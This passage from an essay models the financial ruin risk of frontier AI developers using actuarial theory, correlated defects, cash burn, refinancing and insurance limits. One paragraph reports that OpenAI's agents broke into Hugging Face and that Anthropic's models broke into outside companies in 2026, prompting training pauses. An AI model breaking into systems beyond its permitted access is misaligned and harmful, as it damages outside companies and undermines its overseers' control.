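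If we count the defect as one event, it is a catastrophe, because it adds $49 billion to the cost of an ordinary year, far above the $1 billion threshold. Moderate incidents then cost about $1 billion every year, as before, and catastrophes again dominate in all four senses. The table shows the share due to catastrophic incidents under both ways of counting, with the same starting surplus and income as before.

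| Share due to catastrophic incidents | 1 in 50, claims counted separately | 1 in 50, defect as one event | 1 in 200, claims counted separately | 1 in 200, defect as one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 40% | 80% | 14% | 71% |
| Variance | 68% | almost 100% | 35% | almost 100% |
| Years with a total above $10 billion | 32% | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| Cases of ruin within ten years | 33% | almost 100% | 11% | almost 100% |

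With dependence added to the book, the 1 in 50 catastrophe still contributes most of the variance when claims count separately, because its loss is twice as large as the defect's. It also accounts for every year with losses above $60 billion, since a defect year without a catastrophe costs only about $50 billion.

Treating the defect as one event also changes what "one incident accounts for the worst year" means. The incident would now usually be an ordinary fault that reached a great many customers, which calls for different precautions than an AI-assisted biological attack. To limit the damage from such a fault, a developer might test each update on a small share of its customers first, or make it easy to restore the previous version.

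If the developer found and fixed the defect after a month, the year's moderate losses would be about $5 billion instead of $50 billion, and only the catastrophe could take the total past $10 billion. Fast repair would therefore remove the larger of the two threats to the developer's surplus, even though the defect would be just as likely to occur.

The developer would see little sign of any of this in the correlation between users' losses. If it has 100 million users, each has a 0.01 percent chance of a loss in an ordinary year and a 0.5 percent chance in a defect year. Over all years, the correlation between two users' losses is about 0.003. Kousky and Cooke call a correlation this small a micro-correlation, but it gives the total a standard deviation of $9.6 billion, nearly a thousand times the original figure.

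Allowing the moderate losses to vary in size would not change the result much. Suppose they follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5 and the same average of $100,000, and leave out the separate catastrophe. The number of incidents still has a light tail, because it is Poisson with one of two averages, so the single-large-loss principle holds in the limit. But a total of $10 billion is hundreds of times as likely to come from the defect as from any single loss. To pass $60 billion, the developer would usually need both a defect year and one loss of about $10 billion. The simple formula, the expected number of incidents times the probability that one exceeds $60 billion, gives only a tenth of the true probability.

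### Data for estimating dependence

To replace these invented figures, a developer would need to know how often shared defects occur, how many customers they reach, how much they raise the rate of harm, and how long they last. Little of this is available for AI. In *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, which treats AI subscriptions as a form of insurance, Gomes (2026) writes that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate tail dependence directly. In Gomes's view, the only available substitutes are cloud outages, attacks through shared software and faulty model updates.

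Gomes's own simulation shows how much risk a provider can miss by assuming that subscribers behave independently. In it, 10,000 subscribers each pay $50 a week, so the provider takes in $500,000 and spends about $300,000 serving them. If subscribers behave independently, the cost stays below $310,000 in 99 percent of weeks. But a faulty update that made every task take 70 percent more computation would raise the cost to about $510,000, more than the provider's income, and adding subscribers would not help. Gomes lists this kind of fault among the shocks that his simulation leaves out.

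Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for the part of the risk that pooling can't remove. If a common failure occurs with probability q, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q)(average loss with the failure − average loss without it)²

as the number of customers grows. In the reworked book with 100 million users, the average loss per user is $500 in a defect year and $10 in other years. With a q of 1 in 25, the formula gives a standard deviation of $96 per user, which is the same $9.6 billion in total.

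The formula is simple, but q is hard to estimate. Xu, Dai and colleagues say that no completed claim histories for AI agents exist yet, so they combine simulated customers with 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, a public database of 10,037 security incidents, and 31 public cases that indicate the dollar size of losses. These data can help price individual claims, but records of separate incidents are much less useful for estimating how often one failure affects everyone.

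Cloud outages are more informative about reach, because providers often publish when an outage began and ended and which services it affected. They are a poor guide to how long a model fault would last, because customers notice within minutes that a service has stopped, whereas a model that gives subtly wrong answers might go uncorrected for months. OpenAI's two disruptions on 25 July 2026 lasted a combined 85 minutes. In the illustrative book, a fault that made incidents 50 times as frequent for that long would add only about 80 incidents and $8 million. The same fault would add $49 billion if it lasted a year.

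An outage also causes a different kind of harm from a faulty model. The harm is mostly lost working time, which stops accumulating when service resumes. A faulty model can leave behind damaged files or insecure software that goes on causing losses after the model is repaired. Attacks through shared software are closer to the faulty model, since a hidden weakness can remain on customers' machines, but they usually involve an attacker who chooses when and how to use it.

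A developer could also look for dependence in its own monthly totals. The book's moderate incidents would average 833 a month, with a standard deviation of 29 if they were independent. A standard deviation of 290 would be strong evidence of a common cause, and a year of monthly totals would be enough to detect a spread that large, even though no pair of customers showed a visible correlation.

Such a test would first have to adjust for growth in AI use. Kousky and Cooke divided flood claims by local income so that development in flood-prone counties would not look like an increase in risk. AI use has grown much faster than that development, rising nineteenfold in two years on the usage index that Trout and colleagues describe. Without this adjustment, almost any two series of incident counts would seem correlated simply because both had grown.

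Monthly totals can only reveal shared faults that have already happened. The defect in the reworked book has a 66 percent chance of not occurring in a given decade, and until it does, the incidents look independent. Milder faults are more common and could provide some evidence. If developers recorded the model version behind each loss, they could compare incident rates before and after every update and see how many customers each fault reached and how long it lasted. Extrapolating from faults that double the incident rate to one that multiplies it by 50 would still require an assumption about the tail.

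## Ruin when the surplus is fixed and when it moves

A developer's chance of ruin depends on the distribution of its yearly losses, how much money it has to absorb them, and whether that money will still be there when they occur. Premise 3 assumes a given reserve and a steady income, neither of which responds to losses. Under those assumptions, heavy-tailed losses do make one enormous incident the usual cause of ruin. But the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic change much faster than the premise allows.

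### The Cramér–Lundberg model

The standard model of ruin takes its name from the Swedish actuaries Harald Cramér and Filip Lundberg. Aurzada and Buck (2019), in *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital*, describe a firm that starts with a surplus u and receives income at a steady rate c. Its losses follow the collective risk model with Poisson frequency, arriving at a rate λ and averaging μ. The surplus at time t is

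U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + … + X_N(t)),

where N(t) is the number of losses so far. Ruin occurs if U(t) ever falls below zero. When average losses per year, λμ, exceed c, ruin is certain whatever the starting surplus, as Amini, Cao and colleagues (2023) note in *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Processes in Stochastic Networks*. When c is larger, the probability of ruin depends on the tail of the losses.

For light-tailed losses, the probability falls exponentially as the surplus grows. It is close to ke^(−Ru) for some constant k, where R is the positive solution of

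λ(E[e^(RX)] − 1) = cR.

The developer in the earlier example has 400 losses a year averaging $2 million and sets aside $1 billion a year. If the losses are exponentially distributed, R is 0.1 per million dollars and k is 0.8. The chance of ruin is then 1 in 28,000 with a surplus of $100 million and 1 in 600 million with a surplus of $200 million.

In this case, when the developer with $100 million fails, it has typically gone through about five months in which losses were 25 percent more frequent and 25 percent larger than usual. About 200 losses, rather than a single one, use up the surplus, and the last leaves an average deficit of only $2 million.

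Subexponential losses lead to a different formula, usually credited to Paul Embrechts and Noël Veraverbeke. For a large surplus, the probability of ruin is approximately

λ/(c − λμ) · ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > y) dy.

Strictly, the condition applies to the integral of the tail, but Pareto losses with α above 1 and lognormal losses both satisfy it. The formula follows from assuming that a single loss causes ruin. After t years without an enormous loss, the surplus has grown to about u + (c − λμ)t. Losses large enough to exhaust it then arrive at a rate of λ · P(X > u + (c − λμ)t). Adding up this rate over all future times, with y as the surplus at each time, gives the integral.

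If losses follow a power law, the probability of ruin falls with the surplus u only as u^(−(α−1)). If the same developer has Pareto losses with an α of 1.5 and the same $2 million average, a surplus of $10 billion leaves a 2.2 percent chance of ruin. Doubling the surplus lowers that chance only to 1.5 percent, and cutting the chance to a tenth of 2.2 percent would take a surplus of $1 trillion. With an α of 3, the chance at $10 billion would be about 1 in 42 million.

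The deficit after ruin is also much larger. In the power-law case, the probability that it exceeds x is about (1 + x/u)^(−(α−1)). With α = 1.5 and a starting surplus u of $10 billion, the median deficit is $30 billion.

These are the probabilities of ruin at any future time. Because the developer's surplus grows by about $200 million a year, only 9 percent of the 2.2 percent chance of ruin falls within the first ten years. Half of it lies more than 150 years away, which few people planning for an AI company would care about.

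The surplus moves in this model, since only its starting value and the rate of income are fixed. A simpler test compares each year's losses with a constant sum, such as $11 billion for a developer with $10 billion in reserve and $1 billion in income. With an α of 1.5, both approaches put the chance of failure in the first year at about 1 in 4,700. Over 1,000 years, the chance of failure is 19 percent under the annual test and 1.7 percent under the Cramér–Lundberg model, because in the model the developer keeps the money it doesn't lose. The annual test can also understate the risk, because a developer whose income falls a little short of its ordinary losses would pass almost every year while slowly using up its surplus.

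### A surplus that changes with the business

Anthropic's revenue has grown too fast for a constant c to describe the company. It was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which summarises Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Growth can make a company safer. If the surplus, the income and the number of incidents all double while severities keep the same distribution, then λ/(c − λμ) stays the same and only u changes. With α = 1.5, this doubling cuts the chance of ruin from 2.2 to 1.5 percent. Moderate losses become even less dangerous, because their total varies less relative to the surplus. Only an enormous loss can still ruin the company, which strengthens the single-incident answer. The benefit disappears if each loss also doubles, for example because every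 fault reaches twice as many customers.

Growth can also use up money faster than it brings money in. The table compares the two companies' finances in 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | about 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion expected for the year | +$3.9 billion in the first half |
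| Commitments to buy computing | about $750 billion | about $800 billion |

The quarterly figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI's operating loss is an adjusted figure, and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cites a Financial Times estimate of $13.5 billion. The figures for OpenAI's commitments come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in a blog post, Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), and those for Anthropic's cash flow and commitments come from thezvi.

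*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. That figure matters little here because most of it is an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss was $693 million.

OpenAI's surplus shrinks even without an incident. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the company's expected cash use for 2026 about 80 percent above an earlier figure. At $45 billion a year, OpenAI burns the equivalent of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement every 12 days. In the model, its income is negative before any incident, so ruin is certain unless revenue catches up or investors keep supplying money. The rule that ruin can occur only at the moment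 of a loss also fails, because a company that burns cash can run out on a day without an incident.

Incidents then mainly affect when the money runs out. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and uses $45 billion in the first year and $40 billion in the second. It would run out after about thirteen and a half months. A $10 billion incident at the start would shorten that to less than eleven months, but the developer would need new funding either way.

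A commercial disappointment could cost as much as a catastrophe. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in cash in 2027 while its revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue were only $50 billion and spending did not change, OpenAI would need $95 billion, close to the $100 billion cost of the catastrophe in the illustrative book. Spending would probably fall too, since fewer customers need less computing, but long-term contracts limit how quickly it can fall.

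Anthropic is in a stronger position, since the illustrative catastrophe would leave it with $31 billion of its $131 billion in cash. But that cash also has to cover large fixed payments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. The SpaceXAI payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, and $31 billion would cover about ten months at that rate.

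A sudden fall in sales could therefore use up Anthropic's surplus without any large claim. Its costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. If revenue halved and costs did not fall, it would lose about $36 billion a year and run out of cash in a little over three and a half years. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third-quarter rate, losing all five would reduce its revenue by $17 billion a year, eleven times the size of its copyright settlement.

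### A surplus held in a volatile asset

A developer that needs money in an emergency may have to sell new shares, whose value can change quickly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October 2026, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. If a developer counts the money it could raise by selling shares as part of its surplus, it holds much of that surplus in a volatile asset.

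Fan, Xiong and Yang (2018), in *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments*, study a firm that keeps its whole surplus in such an asset. The asset has an expected return of a per year, called its drift, and a volatility of σ, the standard deviation of its yearly return on a logarithmic scale. Fan and colleagues prove that ruin is certain if

2a/σ² ≤ 1,

whatever the starting surplus and even if no loss can exceed a small maximum.

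With a drift of 20 percent and a volatility of 70 percent, 2a/σ² is 0.4/0.49, or about 0.82, so ruin is certain. This may seem odd for an asset with an expected return of 20 percent a year. But the logarithm of its value has a drift of only

a − σ²/2 = 0.20 − 0.245 = −0.045

a year. After ten years, the average value of $1 invested in the asset is $7.39 but the median is only 64 cents. A few very successful outcomes raise the average, while in most cases the investor loses money.

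The proof first shows that the surplus will at some point fall below a certain level, however high it starts. From there, an ordinary loss has some minimum chance of taking the surplus lower before it recovers. The surplus keeps falling back below that level until losses use it up.

Even if ruin is certain to happen eventually, it may take a long time. Ignoring income and losses, the asset in this example has a 36 percent chance of falling by 90 percent at some point within ten years. That would reduce a $10 billion surplus to $1 billion, about the cost of one ordinary year in the illustrative book.

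A less volatile asset makes survival possible but can still give the chance of ruin a power-law tail. If σ is 50 percent, 2a/σ² is 1.6. For a firm whose income exceeds its average losses, and whose individual losses never exceed M, Fan and colleagues show that the probability of ruin is at most

(M/u)^(2a/σ² − 1).

With a maximum loss of $20 million and a surplus of $10 billion, this upper limit on the probability of ruin is 2.4 percent. The true probability may be lower, but the limit is about the same as the probability of ruin from Pareto losses with an α of 1.5 and a fixed surplus. A developer could therefore appear to have the risk of ruin that heavy-tailed losses produce, even if none of its losses were heavy-tailed.

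Holding part of the surplus in cash greatly lowers the risk of ruin. *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments* (Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva, 2026) models a firm that keeps a constant fraction of its reserve in the risky asset and the rest in a bank account. If the bank pays 4 percent and the firm puts half its reserve into the asset with 20 percent drift and 70 percent volatility, the whole reserve has 12 percent drift and 35 percent volatility. The ratio 2a/σ² rises to 1.96, so ruin is no longer certain.

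Promyslov and colleagues also show that the power law can be a poor guide at realistic levels of capital. It becomes accurate only when the surplus is far above

2θ/((1 + θ)σ²)

years of income, where θ is the proportion by which income exceeds average losses. For insurers with moderately volatile investments, this comes to about eight years of premiums, while their capital is usually one or two years' worth. In one of their examples, a firm that relied on the power law would put 54 percent of its reserve in the risky asset, when the exact solution recommends 24 percent. A developer with $1 billion in income, a θ of 0.25 and a volatility of 50 percent would need far more than $1.6 billion for the formula to apply. At $10 billion, the formula is probably a reasonable guide.

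The theorem of Fan and colleagues does not fit Anthropic well, because Anthropic's $131 billion does not shrink when investors lower their valuation of the company. It better fits a developer that has little cash and relies on the value of its shares. Such a developer would most likely fail from ordinary losses after a fall in its valuation, rather than from a single large incident.

The fall in value may also have the same cause as the losses. *Local Uniform Asymptotics for a Non-Standard Risk Model* (Konstantinides, Passalidis and Yuan, 2026) models a shock that immediately changes the value of a firm's investments and leads to claims after a delay, much as lawsuits might follow an AI incident. The paper proves that an extreme total still comes from one large shock, under certain conditions on the claims and on how far investments can fall. But the claims from that shock can be much smaller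 than the original surplus. If a shock cut a developer's $10 billion surplus by 60 percent, claims of just over $4 billion would then ruin it.

### Incidents that reduce income and funding

Suppose a developer has revenue of $68 billion a year, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. An incident costs it $1 billion directly and reduces its revenue by a fifth, or $13.6 billion, for a year. If its other costs stay the same, the total loss is $14.6 billion. A developer with a $10 billion surplus would fail, although the direct damage was a tenth of its surplus.

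Lost business also makes ruinous incidents more common. If every dollar of direct damage from a large incident cost the developer another two dollars in lost business, direct damage of $3.3 billion would exhaust a $10 billion surplus. With an α of 1.5, losses above $3.3 billion are 5.2 times as frequent as losses above $10 billion. In these cases a single incident still causes ruin, but it can be much smaller.

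The events of 2026 provide a limited test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside companies, announced in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

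Revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters. OpenAI's growth accelerated in the quarter of the attack. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the previous quarter, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI did worse after September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal projections. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, blame a cool reception for the GPT-6.2 model, though the timing also fits an effect of the September pause. OpenAI's share of businesses' combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic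 rose to almost 60 percent after the release of GPT-6 and then fell back to the mid-30s. A general loss of trust in AI developers would not explain why customers moved to Anthropic, which had also disclosed incidents.

OpenAI is falling about $12 billion a year short of its projections. The pauses might have contributed by delaying or weakening GPT-6.2, though no evidence for this has appeared. If they caused even a tenth of the shortfall, they would cost $1.2 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's copyright settlement.

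Investors became more cautious. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI cut its planned funding round by $10 billion in October and lowered its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The cuts followed a report that its annual revenue was about $20 billion lower than investors had believed, and came during a wider fall in technology shares. OpenAI still raised $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*.

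The test shows that a developer can attack another company, pause some of its training and go on growing for at least one quarter, but not how customers would respond to a worse incident. The victims in 2026 were mostly outside companies, and the known damage was small. A defect that destroyed customers' data, or a pause in model sales rather than training, would give customers a more direct reason to leave.

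One developer's incident could also reduce another's surplus. Anthropic warns investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An incident at another developer would not appear in Anthropic's records of its own losses.

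*Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (Palmowski, 2021) models a firm whose income, rate of losses and size of losses all depend on the state of its environment, which changes at random. Each change can also bring a one-off loss. A backlash against a developer could be modelled as one of these states. If a developer gains $1 billion a year in normal times but loses $3 billion a year during a backlash, and the lengths of backlashes are exponentially distributed with a mean of two years, a backlash that begins when the developer has $10 billion has a 19 percent chance of lasting long enough to ruin it. This could be true even if the developer were comfortably profitable across all years and no individual loss were large.

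A backlash is most dangerous for a developer that needs new funding. For example, a developer might have $30 billion in cash and spend $45 billion a year. If a $1 billion incident makes investors postpone its next funding round by nine months, it runs out of money in less than eight. It would have survived without the incident, even though ordinary operations used 97 percent of the cash. The incident's direct loss barely qualifies it as catastrophic on California's scale, and an incident half that size would have had the same result.

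Failure can also spread through contracts. In the model by Amini and colleagues, each firm that fails imposes losses on the firms it has obligations to, and some of those may then fail too. A developer that stopped paying for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing would leave its suppliers with idle data centres and debts. The suppliers might then be unable to build the capacity that other developers had ordered.

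### Refinancing after a loss

In the classical model, a firm is ruined as soon as its surplus falls below zero. In practice, investors may rescue a firm if they expect it to be profitable later. Aurzada and Buck model this by giving the firm a probability of finding an investor who will support it until its surplus returns to zero. This probability can depend on the size of the deficit.

If it does not, the result is simple. Let p be the probability of a rescue and ρ the ratio of average losses to income, λμ/c. The chance of ruin is the classical one multiplied by

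1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 − pρ).

For a developer with $800 million in average losses and $1 billion in income, ρ is 0.8. A 90 percent chance of rescue then reduces the chance of ruin to 36 percent of its classical value, rather than 10 percent, because a firm that has just returned to zero will probably need rescuing again. A 50 percent chance of rescue prevents only one ruin in six.

Investors would normally be less willing to cover a larger deficit. Aurzada and Buck show that, with light-tailed losses, refinancing still reduces the probability of ruin by a constant factor as the starting surplus grows. If losses are heavy-tailed and the chance of refinancing falls to zero for very large deficits, refinancing makes no difference in that limit, because ruin usually comes with a deficit too large for anyone to cover.

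Refinancing makes a difference at realistic amounts. For Pareto losses with an α of 1.5, the table shows the share of ruins in which a funding round would be large enough to cover the deficit. The smaller round is the most that OpenAI was seeking in November 2026, and the larger is the $65 billion that Anthropic raised earlier that year, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

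| Starting surplus | $20 billion round | $65 billion round |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 42% | 63% |
| $100 billion | 9% | 22% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 3% |

A funding round of a given size helps less as the starting surplus grows, because it takes a larger loss to exhaust a larger surplus. When a developer that starts with a $10 billion surplus is ruined, even a $65 billion round fails to cover the deficit in more than a third of cases.

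Borrowing has a limit too. If a developer earns $1 billion a year and pays 10 percent interest, it can never repay a debt above $10 billion from its income, because the interest is more than it earns. Aurzada and Buck's theorem covers this case, along with models in which a firm can operate with a negative surplus for a limited time before creditors close it.

Refinancing works best between losses, so their timing matters. A developer with $10 billion could survive two $8 billion losses if it had time to raise more money after the first. If both came in the same month, it would need another $6 billion immediately, while investors were still trying to find out whether a third loss was coming. Spreading payments over several years, as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon spill, gives a company more time to raise money.

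Raising money before an incident avoids this problem. Anthropic announced its $65 billion round, at an expected valuation of $965 billion, before the summer's incidents became public. OpenAI's November round came afterwards. The lower valuation cost OpenAI's owners little, since raising $20 billion takes about 1.6 percent of a company worth $1.25 trillion and 1.4 percent of one worth $1.4 trillion. If an incident cut the valuation to $100 billion, the same $20 billion would take about a fifth of the company. Investors might refuse to invest if they expected most of their money to go to people with claims against the company.

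### One large loss or a bad year

Proportional growth and reliable refinancing strengthen the case that ruin would come from a single incident, because they protect a developer much better from moderate losses than from an enormous one. Persistent cash burn and a volatile surplus weaken that case, since either can leave a developer with too little money to cover an ordinary year's losses. Lost customers and withdrawn funding can strengthen or weaken it. If they follow one large incident, they add to its cost, but if they result from a recession, a disappointing model or another developer's incident, moderate losses may be enough to ruin the company.

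In the illustrative book of losses, the risk of ruin depends heavily on refinancing. Suppose the developer starts every year with a surplus of $10 billion, and its income normally covers its $1 billion in moderate losses. In one year in 20, a slump in sales leaves it $9.5 billion short before it pays for any incidents. The remaining $500 million is too little to cover the moderate losses, so the surplus runs out. The $100 billion catastrophe occurs independently of the slump, and no investor will cover it.

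The table gives the share of ruins that involve the catastrophe, depending on how likely the developer is to find new funding during a slump.

| Chance of refinancing in a slump | Catastrophe 1 in 50 | Catastrophe 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 9% |
| 60% | 51% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% |

If a developer has no access to new funding, most cases of ruin come from moderate losses in a bad year, even at the higher probability of catastrophe. If it has a 99 percent chance of refinancing, the catastrophe causes nearly all of them. The distribution of incident losses is the same in every row, so two developers with identical incident records could have different main causes of ruin.

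## Losses larger than the developer can pay

If a developer with assets A owes its victims L and cannot raise new money, it can pay at most the smaller of L and A. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes two results of being judgment-proof, or unable to pay all of L. Victims go partly uncompensated, and the developer has too little financial reason to prevent losses larger than A.

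### The catastrophe in the developer's accounts

Suppose the developer in the illustrative book has $20 billion in assets. The 1 in 50 catastrophe still costs society $2 billion a year in expectation, but it costs the developer only 0.02 × $20 billion, or $400 million a year, because the developer can't lose more than its assets. Moderate incidents add $1 billion a year to both expected losses if the developer pays for all of them. They therefore make up most of the developer's expected loss, even though the catastrophe makes up most of society's.

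| | Society, 1 in 50 | Developer, 1 in 50 | Society, 1 in 200 | Developer, 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of moderate incidents | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected cost of catastrophe | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Catastrophe's share of expected loss | 67% | 29% | 33% | 9% |
| Standard deviation due to catastrophe | $14 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.1 billion | $1.4 billion |

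When losses are capped at what the developer can pay, the catastrophe no longer dominates expected loss. It still accounts for nearly all the variance in the developer's own losses and causes every year with losses above $10 billion.

The developer gets a smaller share of the benefit from some precautions than from others. Halving the chance of the catastrophe saves society $1 billion a year and the developer $200 million. An emergency shutdown system that left the chance unchanged but cut the damage from $100 billion to $30 billion would save society $1.4 billion a year. It would save the developer nothing, because the developer would lose its $20 billion in either case.

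When losses come in every size, the effect of the cap depends on the tail. For Pareto losses, the average amount by which a loss exceeds A is

∫_A^∞ (m/x)^α dx = m^α A^(1−α)/(α − 1).

Dividing by the average loss, αm/(α − 1), gives the share of the expected loss that lies beyond the developer's assets:

(m/A)^(α−1)/α.

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an average of $2 million, a developer with $20 billion in assets would be unable to pay 28 percent of the expected loss when the tail exponent α is 1.1, but only 0.4 percent when α is 1.5. A developer can therefore face heavy-tailed losses and still bear nearly all of their expected cost.

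The table also rests on the doubtful assumption that the developer pays for every moderate harm. Contracts limit what business customers can recover, and many injured users never sue. If the developer paid for only a fifth of the moderate harm, it would pay $200 million a year for that harm, and the catastrophe would again account for two-thirds of its expected loss. The cap shifts a developer's attention towards moderate harms only if the developer pays for a larger share of them than of the catastrophe.

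### Whether developers could pay

In December 2025, Trout considered whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion. He chose that sum because it is about the most commercial insurance that a single company can buy. The largest individual policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several.

Trout found it extremely unlikely that having to pay $20 billion would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere were in a much weaker position, with annual revenues of about $30 million and $100 million. Most of their value lay in software and staff, which creditors would find hard to sell. He thought that OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, might raise the money from investors, but that they might instead rush to sell their shares.

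Anthropic's finances have changed the most since then. Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its value at $60 billion, and he thought a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt it unless investors stepped in. By late 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay $20 billion from its own funds. In the book, once the developer's assets exceed $50 billion, a 1 in 50 catastrophe costs it more in expectation than moderate incidents do.

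OpenAI would probably still need investors' help, since it expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 without any such liability.

Larger disasters could leave even Anthropic unable to pay the full damages. Friedman cites an estimate that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage, which Anthropic's cash would barely cover. The same cash would cover less than 1 percent of what the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States.

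A solvent developer might not have to pay for all the harm either. According to Trout and colleagues, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $150 billion, of which lost lives and property accounted for only about $56 billion. They attribute most of the rest to fear changing how consumers behaved. A hotel that lost guests in a general slump would struggle to recover the money from whoever caused it. In a similar disaster, a developer could pay everything a court ordered and still leave more than half the cost to others.

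Insurance adds little to what developers can pay. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank study, cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and 0.3 percent of the illustrative catastrophe. According to CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement from its own balance sheet. Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement. Neither source gives Anthropic's total cover.

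National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sells it.

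OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance subsidiaries that a company owns and funds itself. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it increases the total the company can pay only if it buys outside reinsurance.

### What the cap leaves out

Trout had expected judgment-proofness, a firm's inability to pay all the damages it owes, to be the industry's main problem, but concluded that it was not. The standard model counts only the money a firm has now and leaves out future profits and anything else its owners value.

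A developer's future profits can be worth far more than its current assets. If a catastrophe would destroy the entire value of a $1.5 trillion company, a 1 in 50 annual chance of that catastrophe costs the owners $30 billion a year in expectation. That is fifteen times the catastrophe's direct expected cost to society in the illustrative book. Owners who took the risk seriously would have ample reason to reduce it, even if the company had little cash.

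But future profits also give the owners a reason to move quickly. Suppose delaying a new model would cut the year's chance of catastrophe from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 but cost the company 2 percent of its value, because customers would move to rivals. The owners would gain $15 billion from the lower risk and lose $30 billion in future business, so they would prefer not to wait. Society would lose much less from the delay, since most of the business would go to other developers.

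Trout thinks this race for customers distorts developers' decisions at least as much as the cap on their losses. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Competition encourages developers to fix common errors, because customers prefer a reliable product. But customers can hardly tell whether a developer has made a catastrophe less likely, so reducing that risk wins few sales. Even a developer rich enough to pay for any disaster could therefore neglect the largest risks.

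Criminal liability can reach executives whom a damages award would not, because they can be imprisoned even if the company is bankrupt. A fine would only add to the company's debts. Italy's 2025 AI law includes criminal provisions, according to CSIS. Prosecutors would usually have to connect the harm to something a particular executive knew or did, which could be difficult if nobody had foreseen how the model would behave. The threat of prison may therefore do more to discourage executives from hiding a known danger than from taking an uncertain risk.

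Executives may also have motives unrelated to punishment or profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, according to Friedman. Someone who believes that has a strong personal reason to be careful, but may also hurry if he expects less careful rivals to develop the technology first. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he held back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming anyway and he would rather take part.

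### How insurers limit their losses

Many business insurance policies say nothing about AI, so they may cover harm from it by default. Insurers have begun to remove that cover. In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains what each one removes:

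- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

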